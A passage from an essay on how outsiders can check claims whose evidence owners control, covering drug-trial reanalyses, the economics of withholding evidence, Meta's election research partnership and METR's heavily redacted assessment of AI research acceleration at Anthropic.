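Two of the reanalysts had conflicts of interest. One had been an expert witness against GSK in lawsuits over paroxetine, and lawyers suing the company had paid another for advice on Study 329. To guard against bias, the team followed the original protocol, sent GSK their analysis plan in advance and classified side effects without knowing which drug the patient had taken. They acknowledge that others could classify three of the suicidal events differently. Their finding on suicidal events is consistent with an independent 2004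 FDA analysis of 24 trials, which found suicidal thoughts or behaviour in about 4 percent of young patients on antidepressants and 2 percent on placebo.

In 2012 GSK agreed to pay $3 billion to settle US charges that included promoting paroxetine for adolescents and helping to publish a misleading article. The journal left the article unchanged until 30 September 2025, when it added an expression of concern. By then other papers had cited the article 451 times, according to Retraction Watch's *Controversial Paxil “Study 329” earns expression of concern after critic sues publisher* (2025). The notice, which does not specify the concerns, came three weeks after a lawyer sued to force a retraction.

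A judge dismissed the lawsuit on 24 March 2026, ruling that the article was not a consumer good under the law in question (Retraction Watch, *Judge tosses lawsuit over controversial Paxil ‘Study 329’*, 2026). The journal was still reviewing the article then and does not seem to have announced an outcome since. Other researchers have to account for the problems in such trials themselves. *Comparative efficacy of antidepressants for acute adolescent major depressive disorder* (Gong, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) compared antidepressants for adolescents and tested how far older trials with serious data problems had affected the estimates.

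### Medtronic's bone-growth protein

Medtronic, an American maker of medical devices, sells a protein that stimulates bone growth. Surgeons use it to fuse vertebrae without taking bone from the patient's hip. In 2011 the surgeon Eugene Carragee and colleagues reviewed 13 articles on trials that the industry had sponsored. The articles covered 780 patients who had received the protein and reported no side effects from it at all. Using FDA documents and other sources, Carragee and colleagues estimated that between 10 and 50 percent of patients had complications, depending on the operation.

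Medtronic responded by giving its trial data to Yale University, along with $2.5 million for an outside review. Yale chose two teams, one at the University of York in England and one at Oregon Health & Science University. Each received the patient-level data and worked separately, and Medtronic could not change or block their reports. Yale later offered the data to other researchers.

Both teams published in 2013 and broadly agreed that patients would notice little or no advantage from the protein over a bone graft. The York team found that the protein made successful fusion somewhat more likely and reduced pain slightly. The Oregon team found no proven clinical advantage and concluded that the early articles had misrepresented the benefits and harms.

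The teams gave different estimates of cancer risk. Oregon found that patients who received the protein had 3.45 times the risk after two years, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1.98 to 6.00. York found 1.98 times the risk, with an interval from 0.86 to 4.54, which is consistent with no effect. Cancers were so rare in these trials that small choices about what to count probably account for the gap. If only one team had analyzed the data, readers would not have known that another careful team could reach a different estimate.

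Of the three arrangements, this one is the easiest for a pipeline's owner to copy. Publication came about two years after Medtronic's gift. The company had a reason to agree because critics had already damaged the product's reputation. An owner whose finding everyone believes has much less reason to pay for such a review.

### How often access changes the conclusion

Critics tend to pick cases they already suspect, so these three famous ones cannot show how often trial records contradict published articles. Shanil Ebrahim and colleagues (2014), in *Reanalyses of Randomized Clinical Trial Data*, searched the medical literature and found only 37 published reanalyses. In 13 of them (35 percent), the conclusion about which patients doctors should treat differed from that of the original article. Nine of the 13 supported treating more patients, one supported treating fewer, and three supported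 treating different patients. Most of the 13 did not expose hidden harm. Entirely independent authors wrote only 5 of the 37 reanalyses.

The 35 percent figure is a poor guide to trials in general. Researchers are more likely to publish a reanalysis that changes something, which inflates the figure, but original authors are probably more reluctant than outsiders to overturn their own work, which lowers it.

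Florian Naudet and colleagues (2018) avoided the first problem by taking all 37 trials that *The BMJ* and *PLOS Medicine* had published under strict data-sharing rules. They obtained the data for only 17. They fully reproduced the main results of 14, found errors in two that did not change the conclusions, and could not repeat the last because the article described its methods too briefly.

This is reassuring about the trials whose authors shared their data, but outsiders fully confirmed only 14 of the 37. Naudet's team also started from spreadsheets the original researchers had prepared. If somebody had failed to copy a side effect from a form, as happened in Study 329, the reanalysis would have matched the article.

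Maximilian Siebert and colleagues (2022) asked for the data behind a random sample of the main trials in European drug approvals and received them for only about one in six. The results they could reanalyse mostly held up.

More detailed data can also reveal events that summaries miss. Joshua Wallach and colleagues (2020) studied whether the diabetes drug rosiglitazone causes heart attacks. They could compare GSK's summaries with the patient-level data for 29 trials, and in 26 of those they found more heart attacks in the patient-level data.

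Access to the underlying records seems to help most in detecting fabrication. John Carlisle (2021), an anaesthetist and an editor of the journal *Anaesthesia*, examined 526 trials submitted to the journal. He judged that 44 percent of the 153 with patient-level spreadsheets contained false data, but only 2 percent of the 373 without them. The groups are not comparable, because the journal had requested some of the spreadsheets for trials it already suspected. Even so, many of the signs he found, such as blocks of numbers copied from one patient to another, cannot be seen in an article.

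### Access rules in 2026

Four arrangements now give outsiders some access to drug trials, or at least to someone else's check of them.

| Arrangement | What outsiders get | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| A regulator reanalyses the raw data | The regulator's written review | Only the regulator sees the data |
| A regulator publishes study reports | Thousands of pages, with redactions | No patient-level data |
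| Researchers apply to a repository | Patient-level data for an approved project | The sponsor decides which trials to include |
| Journals require a data-sharing statement | The authors' stated plan | The plan may be not to share |

The FDA has the strongest powers of inspection. It publishes its reviews of approved drugs but not the data, and those reviews made Turner's study possible. In 2018 it began a pilot to publish study reports, but only one company took part, and the agency ended the pilot in 2020. In 2025 it started to publish letters declining to approve drugs, which reveal some problems that companies had not announced.

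Unlike the FDA, the EMA has usually assessed drugs from companies' study reports, and its assessors began analysing patient-level data only in 2022, in a pilot. But it publishes far more than the FDA. Under a policy adopted in 2014, it puts study reports online after it decides on a drug. It suspended most of this work in 2018, when Brexit forced it to move from London to Amsterdam, restarted it in 2023 for new active substances, and planned to widen it from 2025. The policy's second phase, covering patient-level data, has never begun. Canada's regulator has published study reports since 2019, including those for drugs it rejected.

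Companies have put patient-level data from thousands of trials into repositories such as Vivli and the one at Yale, which grew out of the Medtronic review. A researcher submits a proposal to a review panel, signs an agreement, and usually works on a remote computer. This process is better for studying new questions than for investigating suspicions, because researchers have to state a purpose in advance and cannot search freely. Ann Marie Navar and colleagues (2016) found that hardly any of the early requests were meant to check a trial's original result.

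Journals have the weakest rules. Since 2018 the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors has required trial reports to say whether the authors will share data, but it allows them to decline. Naudet and colleagues argue in *Medical journal requirements for clinical trial data sharing* that such statements do not ensure sharing and that journals often apply the policy poorly.

No regulator has comparable powers over most findings from AI pipelines. A drug discovered by a pipeline will eventually go through a trial that the FDA can inspect, but the operators of a pipeline that reports a new material or a pattern in customer data may never have to show anyone their records.

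### Sponsors' objections

Sponsors say that releasing records endangers patients' privacy. Doshi and colleagues reply that companies can redact names and other identifying details, and that the protocol and analysis plan contain none. That does not fully answer the objection, because an unusual age or a rare disease can identify someone in a small trial. The EMA suggests keeping the chance of identifying a patient below 0.09, or about one in eleven. If redaction cannot achieve that without ruining the data, a secure reading room is better than refusal, although a badly designed one can take up a lot of researchers' time, as it did for the Study 329 team, who spent a thousand hours using theirs.

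Commercial secrecy is a weaker reason to withhold trial data once a drug is on sale. Doshi and colleagues found nothing commercially sensitive in the minimally redacted Tamiflu reports they received from the EMA. In 2020 the European Union's highest court ruled that companies must explain how releasing particular passages would harm them, and cannot treat a whole study report as secret. Owners of AI pipelines have a better case for secrecy, because a run record may contain methods that they still use and that a rival could copy. But that doesn't justify withholding everything in the record, such as the number of failed attempts, which seldom helps a competitor much.

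Companies also fear that hostile analysts will search a large data set until they find something damaging. This is reasonable, since an outsider who tries 20 analyses can mislead readers as badly as an owner who does. Doshi and colleagues propose that outsiders register their protocols in advance. In *Open Clinical Trial Data for All?*, a reply published alongside that article, the European regulators Eichler, Abadie and colleagues (2012) accepted that the existing secrecy could not continue. They also warned that independent analysts have their own careers and earlier opinions to defend, and wanted the analysts' work held to the same standards as the sponsor's.

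Hostile analysts can still be right. In 2016 a British tribunal ordered Queen Mary University of London to release data from the PACE trial to a patient. The trial had tested treatments for chronic fatigue syndrome, and the university had argued that participants might be identifiable. The published recovery rate was 22 percent for cognitive behavioural therapy and 7 percent for ordinary medical care. Critics of the trial recalculated the rates using the definition of recovery in its original protocol and got 7 percent and 3 percent. The trial's researchers defended the looser definition behind the published rates, but anyone with the data can now compare the two definitions.

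### What a refusal reveals

In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately showed why withholding evidence can be a bad sign about its quality. Suppose the quality of an owner's evidence is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1. The owner knows the quality and can show or withhold the evidence, but cannot fake it. Outsiders who see no evidence estimate the average quality they can reasonably expect, and the owner wants their estimate to be as high as possible.

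If every owner stayed silent, outsiders would assume their evidence had a quality of 0.5. Owners with better evidence would then gain by showing it. The owners still silent would all be below 0.5, so outsiders would assume 0.25, and owners between 0.25 and 0.5 would also have a reason to show their evidence. This continues until only owners with the very worst evidence have a reason to stay silent. By this argument, a checker should assume that an owner who refuses to show evidence has the worst evidence.

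The conclusion fails if disclosure is costly. Suppose it costs the owner 0.2 in lawyers' fees, redaction or secrets lost to rivals, and let t be the quality at which an owner is indifferent between showing the evidence and hiding it. Showing it gives t − 0.2, and hiding it gives t/2, the average quality below t. These are equal when t = 0.4, so every owner with evidence below 0.4 stays silent. Outsiders then assume that hidden evidence has a quality of 0.2, although some of it is nearly twice as good.

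It also fails if outsiders cannot tell whether the evidence exists, as the accounting scholar Ronald Dye showed in 1985. Suppose that disclosure is free but only half of owners have any evidence. The other half have nothing to show and would average 0.5 if somebody tested their claims. An owner with poor evidence can hide among them. The threshold is the quality that equals the average of everyone who is silent:

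t = (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × t × t/2) / (0.5 + 0.5 × t)

This simplifies to t² + 2t − 1 = 0, which gives t = √2 − 1, or about 0.41. If outsiders know that 99 percent of owners have the evidence, t is about 0.09.

A checker can therefore make a refusal more informative by removing the owner's excuses. Public registers of trials, which record a study before it begins, make it hard to deny that the data exist, and a run record with an outside time stamp could do the same for a pipeline. Offering to sign a confidentiality agreement, pay for the redaction or read the files on the owner's premises reduces the burden of sharing the data. An owner that still refuses has fewer innocent reasons left. Roche kept giving new reasons after the reviewers had answered the old ones, which was more suspicious than any single reason. The same argument applies to withholding parts of a document, including the passages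 that AI companies black out in outside examiners' reports.

How much a refusal counts against a claim also depends on how common refusals are. Mirko Gabelica and colleagues (2022) requested the data behind 1,792 biomedical articles whose authors had promised to share it on request, and 93 percent refused or did not reply. If 92 percent of authors with sound results and 99 percent of those with unsound results fail to share, the likelihood ratio of a refusal is 0.93, and a checker who was 80 percent sure of a claim should then be 79 percent sure. In a field where only 10 percent of authors with sound results refuse but 80 percent of the others do, the ratio is 0.125, and the checker's confidence should fall from 80 percent to 33 percent.

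Evidence is mixed on whether papers contain more errors when their authors do not share data. Jelte Wicherts and colleagues (2011) asked for the data behind 49 psychology articles. Of the 28 whose authors did not share, 7 contained errors that changed whether a result was statistically significant, compared with none of the other 21. A larger study by Michèle Nuijten and colleagues (2017) found no clear link between sharing data and such errors.

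People also tend to be too trusting when someone withholds information. Ginger Zhe Jin, Michael Luca and Daniel Martin (2021) ran laboratory games based on Grossman and Milgrom's model. Players with low numbers often hid them, and the other players guessed too high when they weren't shown a number.

Editors have an advantage over most readers in asking for data, because an author can share the data with them without making them public. Retraction Watch's *CEO of AI company loses paper on cognitive impact of generative AI* (2026) describes an article about how using generative AI affects people's confidence at work. The journal *Technology, Mind, and Behavior* published the article in April 2026 and retracted it within five months because its only author would not share the survey data with the editors. In 2020, two leading medical journals retracted articles after the company Surgisphere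 refused to show auditors its hospital data. When the data are the only evidence for a claim and even a confidential reader cannot see them, nobody else has grounds to rely on the claim, although the refusal does not prove it false.

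## Sending outside examiners in on the owner's terms

An owner who will not let records leave the building can still let people in. Outside examiners can then read the files, question the staff and publish what they conclude, and they may see far more than the owner would ever release. But they enter by invitation, and the owner usually writes the terms. Anyone who reads their report should find out:

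- Who picked the questions. The owner often knows roughly what an inquiry will find, so it can agree to the harmless ones.
- Who ran the analysis. Examiners who send their code to the owner's staff have to trust that the staff ran it on the right data, and on all of it.
- Who paid. An unpaid examiner who hopes for another invitation also depends on the owner.
- What was off limits, and whether the owner could add to the list after the work had begun.
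- Who could redact or block the report, and on what grounds. A right to remove patients' names is much narrower than a right to remove anything that is not already public.
- Whether the examiners could announce the redactions and tell readers which conclusions depended on them. Without that right, a reader cannot tell a complete report from a gutted one.

### Facebook and Instagram in the 2020 election

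In 2020 Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, invited outside academics to join its own researchers in studying how the two platforms affected the US election. As Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2024) explain in *The effects of Facebook and Instagram on the 2020 election*, the lead academics had the final say on the analysis plan, decisions about the data and the text of each paper. They registered their plan before the data were available and took no money from Meta, which could not block any result.

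The project also had an official observer, Michael Wagner of the University of Wisconsin–Madison. He discussed his three years of watching the teams in an interview with Hendrix, *Examining the Meta 2020 US Election Research Partnership* (2023). He attended 350 online meetings, conducted 41 interviews, and read emails, drafts and the journals' reviews.

In one of the experiments, Allcott and colleagues tested what happens when people leave the platforms. Meta put invitations in the feeds of 10.6 million Facebook users and 2.6 million Instagram users. Of these, 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users consented, completed a first survey and met a minimum level of use. The researchers randomly chose 27 percent of them and offered each $150 to stay off the platform for the six weeks before election day. The others could earn $25 by staying off for one week.

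People who left either platform took less part in politics, mainly because they did less of it online. The effects on polarisation, turnout and belief in the election's legitimacy were all close to zero, with narrow margins of error. Leaving Facebook may have reduced self-reported votes for Donald Trump. That effect missed the significance threshold the team had registered in advance, and without a registered threshold someone could easily have presented the effect as the main finding.

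The researchers took turnout data from state voting records and donation data from public files on political giving, so Meta could not have distorted those outcomes by supplying bad data. But Meta drew the samples, switched off the accounts and supplied the figures on platform use. Only about one in 530 of the Facebook users it invited ended up in the analysis, and Allcott and colleagues warn against generalising from people who were willing to leave the platform for the money offered.

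### Michael Wagner's verdict

Wagner concluded that the research was rigorous and trustworthy, but that the project should not be a model for later ones because the academics had "independence by permission". They controlled the design and interpretation, but Meta set the limits and could refuse requests on privacy or legal grounds. Meta also rejected the suggestion that the academics invent new features and test whether they reduced polarisation. The academics could therefore study Facebook as it was or with a simpler feed, but not with new features designed to reduce harm.

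Meta covered the project's costs. The academics never had the raw data on individual users. They checked code and watched Meta's researchers run it on a shared screen. Former Meta employees told Wagner that the company's researchers would answer a precise question truthfully but were unlikely to volunteer anything. One team asked for data on who follows whom, and Meta declined. After *Science* accepted that team's paper, a Meta researcher remarked that network data would have been possible, and that another paper in the project used a different kind of network data. Wagner could not tell whether this was concealment or a misunderstanding. Examiners can reduce the problem by asking for a full list of the data the owner holds before they request specific data.

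Wagner also noted that Meta influenced the order of the work. The project planned 17 papers, and Meta's researchers recommended finishing the experiments first, which they had told him were probably the least likely to find large effects. There were innocent reasons for this order, since experiments are quick to analyse and appeal to leading journals, and the academics agreed to it. But the first four papers led to headlines suggesting that Facebook was not to blame for polarisation, long before the slower studies were ready.

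The academics controlled the papers but not what Meta said about them. Nick Clegg, then the company's president of global affairs, described the first results as part of a growing body of research that found little evidence of harm. *Science* objected to his interpretation, and Wagner agreed with the journal. The academics did persuade Meta not to release Clegg's statement before the papers came out.

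### Emergency changes during an experiment

The best-known criticism of the project concerns a change Meta made to Facebook during one of the experiments. For three months from late September 2020, Andrew Guess and colleagues gave some users a feed that showed the newest posts first, and compared them with users who kept Facebook's usual ranking algorithm. People with the chronological feed saw more content from untrustworthy sources. A reader could conclude that the algorithm protected people from misinformation.

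Around election day, however, Meta had introduced dozens of emergency measures to slow the spread of false claims about voter fraud, some of which changed the ranking algorithm. Chhandak Bagchi and colleagues argued in *Science* in 2024 that the study had not accounted for them. Using separate data on what Facebook users saw, they estimated that the measures cut views of misinformation by at least 24 percent. Only the comparison group had the ranked feed, so the measures made the algorithm look better than it normally was.

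The emergency measures covered about 50 of the experiment's 90 days. If they cut the comparison group's exposure by 24 percent on those days, they cut it by about 13 percent over the whole period. Two feeds that normally gave equal exposure would then have differed by about 15 percent, because 1/0.87 is about 1.15. Guess and colleagues reported an increase of about two-thirds, so by this rough calculation the measures account for only part of it. That part could be larger, because the 24 percent is a minimum.

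Guess and colleagues replied that they had compared the chronological feed with the algorithm Facebook was then using, and had warned readers that results might differ at other times. That is a fair defence of the experiment as a measurement of those three months, but it is not much help to readers who want to know what the algorithm does in an ordinary month, which is what most people thought the study was about.

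The deactivation experiment was much less exposed, because Meta restored the accounts on 4 November. Still, in both cases Meta could change the platform during the experiment. Newspapers reported some of the emergency measures in 2020, but the academics' safeguards did not include a published log of every change to the algorithm. Examiners of an AI pipeline need such a log even more, because an owner may replace the underlying model several times in three months.

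### A data set without half the users

Social Science One was an earlier attempt to give academics access to Facebook's data. Gary King of Harvard and Nathaniel Persily of Stanford founded it in 2018, and several of the academics in the election project came from its network. In 2020 Facebook gave Social Science One's researchers a data set on about 38 million web links that people had shared, with counts of the users who had seen or clicked on each. The company added random noise to the counts to protect privacy.

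In September 2021 Facebook admitted that the American figures left out about half of its US users. They covered only people who had engaged with political pages enough for the company to estimate their politics. Researchers had used these figures for well over a year to study misinformation, and a sample of politically active people is an especially poor guide to how much misinformation an ordinary person sees. Facebook apologised and blamed a technical error.

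Fabio Giglietto of the University of Urbino found the discrepancy without any special access, by comparing the data set with a report Facebook had published on its most widely viewed content. Examiners can do the same by asking for a few totals to compare with figures the owner has published for another purpose, such as company accounts. An owner who makes an honest mistake in preparing the data will not have changed the other document to match.

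### A legal right to platform data

The European Union has tried to replace permission with a right. Article 40 of its Digital Services Act applies to online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, and provides two kinds of access. Qualified researchers can collect data that are already public on a platform, such as posts and view counts. Vetted researchers can also obtain internal data in order to study risks to society in the EU or what companies do to reduce them. The second kind works like this:

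1. The researchers apply to a national regulator. They must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding and show that they can keep the data secure.
2. If the regulator approves, it orders the company to provide the data.
3. The company has 15 days to ask for a change, and may give only two reasons: that it does not have the data, or that access would seriously endanger security or confidential information, including trade secrets.
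4. The regulator decides. The researchers must later publish their results free of charge.

On paper this corrects several of the faults that Wagner found. The researchers choose the question, the company cannot simply refuse, and it has no say over the conclusions. But the detailed rules for internal data came into force only on 29 October 2025, three years after the Act itself. By December 2026 the route was little more than a year old, hardly long enough for researchers to apply, negotiate, analyse the data and publish a paper in a journal.

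So far the clearest results concern public data. In October 2025 the European Commission provisionally found that Meta and TikTok had made it too burdensome for researchers to obtain such data. In December 2025 it fined X €120 million for several breaches, including obstructing researchers' access. Disputes over internal data are still likely to involve trade secrets. Article 40 covers risks from platforms and search engines. Announcing a discovery does not bring a company's research pipeline within its scope, so outside examiners still need the owner's invitation to inspect most pipelines.

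### METR's visit to Anthropic

In 2026 Anthropic invited METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that evaluates advanced AI models, to examine how much AI was accelerating Anthropic's research. Nobody could test this without the company's internal records. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on the assessment from 12 August to 29 October and held about 15 interviews. That is roughly 1,100 hours of work, about as many as the Study 329 team spent reading a third of GSK's case report forms.

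Anthropic gave METR a great deal to look at. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes METR's list, which includes measures of pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text, and of reinforcement learning, the later stage that rewards a model for good answers. The list also includes the computing power used in each area, test scores for internal models, analyses of how much AI speeds up the work, and forecasts for a future model. According to Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, Anthropic could decline individual requests. METR worked from records and interviews, and did not ask to try the unreleased models.

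METR took no payment but accepted free use of Anthropic's models, mostly for analysing the data. One team member had discussed a job with Anthropic and declined an offer, so METR had a colleague without that conflict review this person's work. Even without a fee, METR still depends on companies for access, and it acknowledged that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect that access in future.

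Partway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between making models more capable and making them safer. METR had not yet reached a conclusion, so Anthropic did not suppress a finding, but it presumably already knew the division and could guess what METR would write. Letting an owner cancel a question once it can predict the answer is little better than letting it choose the questions.

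While the work was going on, Anthropic announced wider access for METR. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the company says it cannot publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive. It therefore lets evaluators see the information and publish "evidence and reasoned conclusions". It also says that evaluators should not hold shares in the company they examine. In *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (2026), the Japanese journalist 春夏冬 reports that six METR staff received company hardware and a workspace, and that Anthropic has no veto over the publication of their risk analysis. METR's November report showed that a company can still remove most of the evidence without a veto.

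### An estimate between 1.1 and 2.9

METR's published estimate is based on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's results on many benchmarks into one score. METR compared how fast the scores rose before and after October 2025, and in its main analysis they rose 1.9 times as fast afterwards.

| Basis of the estimate | Recent speed compared with earlier speed |
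|---|---|
| METR's main analysis of Anthropic's scores | 1.9 times (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other choices of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement, using the redacted evidence as well | About 2 times, with 1.3 or 3 no surprise |

The confidence interval is narrower than the real uncertainty. According to Brinsa, it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of which models to include. The wider range comes from changing the assumption about how test question difficulty is distributed, and METR found that most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well. Including other developers' models gives 1.4, which is outside the interval. To explain that gap, METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks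 than other companies' are.

Because METR published the graph, outsiders could test how much the answer depended on how METR drew the lines. In *dprkay's Shortform*, on the forum LessWrong, dprkay (2026) redrew the graph with the help of an AI model. A single jump when Anthropic introduced its larger Mythos models, followed by progress at 1.63 times the old rate, also fit the points quite well. This is still an acceleration, but a smaller one, and a one-time jump is much weaker evidence about future progress than a lasting change of speed.

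The cause of the acceleration is harder to establish. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80 percent of it by October 2026, but stressed how uncertain this was. It thought other factors had probably played a large part in late 2025, and was confident that faster growth in computing power was not the explanation.

nostalgebraist, a commenter on the same forum, used only public scores to propose a different cause (*nostalgebraist's Shortform*). OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, around the time it introduced reasoning models, which companies train by reinforcement learning to work through a problem before answering. Nobody attributed that speedup to AI doing the research, because the AI agents of 2024 were not good enough. Anthropic's progress also roughly doubled in speed, but only in late 2025, so Anthropic may simply have benefited from large-scale reinforcement learning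 a year later than OpenAI.

This is a serious alternative, and the public scores cannot rule it out. METR had seen Anthropic's internal measures of reinforcement learning and may have had good grounds for preferring its own explanation. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, notes that Anthropic redacted those grounds. Ajeya Cotra works for METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the unredacted report, so she could not examine them either.

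### What Anthropic removed

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses at the top that Anthropic "redacted a majority of the evidence we found most informative" for its conclusions about risk. Anthropic could redact any non-public information. In return, METR had the right to disclose that redactions had taken place and whether its findings depended on them. METR also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Bot Mutiny lists the missing evidence as key intermediate measures, estimates of progress in algorithms, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

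That right to announce redactions is valuable because redactions vary so much. METR's report on its 2025 evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5 was also missing some passages. When a reader asked about them, METR's Lucas Sato listed details of a checklist, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning and some context about an interim report. None had affected the conclusions. A reader who knew only that both reports contained redactions would have treated them alike.

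Anthropic made the redactions because the information could help other developers speed up. Brinsa reports that its co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that they made METR's work harder to check. Anthropic's reason is better than the one Roche had for withholding its Tamiflu reports, since Anthropic still uses the methods concerned. But it means that the more important a piece of evidence is to the claim, the more likely it is to be secret. Anthropic had the same difficulty earlier in 2026, when it attributed a jump in the abilities of its model Mythos Preview to human researchers. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* quotes the company's admission that its interviews with those researchers were its most direct evidence and also the hardest to substantiate in public.

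Announcing redactions also doesn't reveal what the owner left out before the examiners arrived. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, on Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, mentions no specific redactions that Anthropic wanted comment on. But the risk report relied heavily on internal tests and a staff survey that Anthropic had only summarised, and METR did not review whether leaving out the rest was appropriate.

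### Two versions of one statement

The clearest benefit of the visit was that METR could compare Anthropic's public statements with its private ones. In August 2026 Anthropic said publicly that AI had sped up its work considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, the private version of the same report gave a central estimate just below 2. The company thought this was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version.

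The public sentence was consistent with the central estimate, since 1.97 is less than 2. It was still misleading, because a reader would naturally take it to mean that the company was fairly sure and that the true figure was well below 2. METR thought "roughly two" would have been more informative. This mattered because Anthropic had tied an early-warning threshold to the speed of its research. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the evaluators agree with the company that catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but find it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. According to Cotra, Anthropic stated in a securities filing the week METR published that it "may imminently meet" its policy's threshold for dramatic acceleration due to AI. Cotra concluded from METR's report that the company seemed to have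 crossed it already.

METR (2026) had caught a smaller error in the same way on an earlier visit, when it reviewed the February risk report. Anthropic had counted one missing answer in its staff survey as a "no", which nobody could have discovered from the published summary alone. METR also judged that the evidence presented did not adequately support Anthropic's conclusion that the risk was very low, though it agreed with the conclusion because of other evidence, including its own tests.

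### OpenAI's loss figures

On 22 November 2026 OpenAI did nearly the opposite and published a series of internal measurements without inviting anyone in. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) gives the log-perplexity, or loss, of the company's models over several years. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). Its log-perplexity is the average of −log p over a long text, where p is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. Lower values mean better predictions. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledged that the figures would help competitors see where the company stood, but thought shared safety measures were urgent enough to justify publishing them.

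overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists some of the values: about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, about 0.91 for GPT-4, and about 0.76 for a model that began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. With natural logarithms, these correspond to typical probabilities of 37, 40 and 47 percent for the correct next token.

Two days later, METR published its own analysis of the figures. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to the 13 models. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. In the debate that followed, gw (2026) pointed out in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had reportedly struggled to scale up pretraining for two years. Its president, Greg Brockman, had described the model that ended this period as two years of research coming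 to fruition at once. The faster fall may therefore reflect OpenAI catching up through ordinary human effort, an explanation gw thought METR should have discussed.

This argument took place within days because anybody could use the numbers. Outsiders could move the date of the break, leave out a model or compare the curve with public events. But they could not remeasure the loss, because they had neither the base models nor the test text, which came from OpenAI's own code. If AI models wrote some of that code, for example, later models from the same company might predict it unusually well, and reanalyzing the 13 numbers would not reveal this. Outsiders could test for it by writing fresh text and asking OpenAI to report each model's loss on it, although they would still have to trust the reported figures.

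A second measure can also show how much weight a published one deserves. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, released his company's own loss curve in reply and explained that loss doesn't account for reinforcement learning, which teaches a model much of what makes it useful. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), broader measures of capability show no break like the one in OpenAI's loss. METR hypothesized that this is because models may differ in how well they use long answers.

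Anthropic released its curve a month after METR's heavily redacted report. A company may have to keep the details of a training method secret, but it can evidently publish some internal measures of its results, especially after a rival has done so.

### Relying on a verdict without its evidence

Six weeks before METR's report on Anthropic, *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) set out what such a report should achieve. Other scientists would have to trust that the evaluators were not lying, but they should be able to read the evidence and form their own view on difficult questions rather than rely on the evaluators' judgement. Publishing the evidence also lets outsiders distinguish good evaluators from lenient ones. When a company redacts most of the evidence, readers have only the examiners' testimony, and its value depends on the company's terms as well as on the examiners.

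Suppose examiners would report a doubling in speed with probability 80 percent if it had happened and 10 percent if it had not. A report of a doubling then has a likelihood ratio of 8, which would raise a reader's confidence from 50 to 89 percent. Now suppose there is also a 20 percent chance that the owner's choice of data would have led them to report a doubling whether or not it had happened. The two probabilities become 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 = 0.84 and 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.28. The ratio falls to 3, and the reader's confidence reaches only 75 percent. Even perfect examiners could not bring the ratio above 1/0.2, or 5, because they cannot correct for the owner's selection by analyzing the selected data more carefully.

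Readers have some reasons to think that chance is low. METR complained openly about the redactions, corrected Anthropic's August statement and had earlier judged the evidence in the company's February report inadequate. It is also unclear which answer Anthropic would have wanted, since faster research pleases investors but worries regulators. Readers can therefore be fairly confident that Anthropic's progress has sped up, which the published scores also support. How much it has sped up is much less certain. The claim that AI caused most of the acceleration depends almost entirely on METR's judgement, which METR itself called substantially uncertain.

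Readers should be most careful when they draw further conclusions from such a verdict. Cotra reasoned that if overall progress is twice as fast as before while computing power grows at its old rate, Anthropic's methods must be improving about 2.5 to 3 times as fast. This holds if better methods used to contribute between one and two times as much to progress as extra computing power did. On a simple model in which researchers' labour and experiments matter equally, the boost to labour is the square of this, or about 6 to 9 times. If overall progress is only 1.4 times as fast, the same steps give a boost to labour of about 3 times, and across METR's published range of 1.1 to 2.9 the result runs from 1.3 to 23 times.

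There are remedies besides more disclosure. Mowshowitz endorsed a proposal that the US Congress subpoena Anthropic, which would put the full report before people the company did not invite. Less drastically, a second group of examiners could read the same unredacted evidence and write its own verdict before seeing METR's, as the two teams did with Medtronic's data. METR reported that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that Anthropic's own researchers were unsure how to put it together. If both groups reached the same verdict separately, readers would have some assurance that it did not depend on one group's judgement, and Anthropic would not have to publish any more of the evidence.

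## Rebuilding the pipeline, or reaching the result by another route

A checker without access to the records or the original pipeline can still build a substitute from the published description. If the substitute produces the claimed result, the claim is much better supported. If it doesn't, either the claim is wrong or the builders made a mistake, and the owner will usually blame the builders. Google and its critics have argued over this since 2022 in a dispute about computer chip layout.

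### Google's chip layouts

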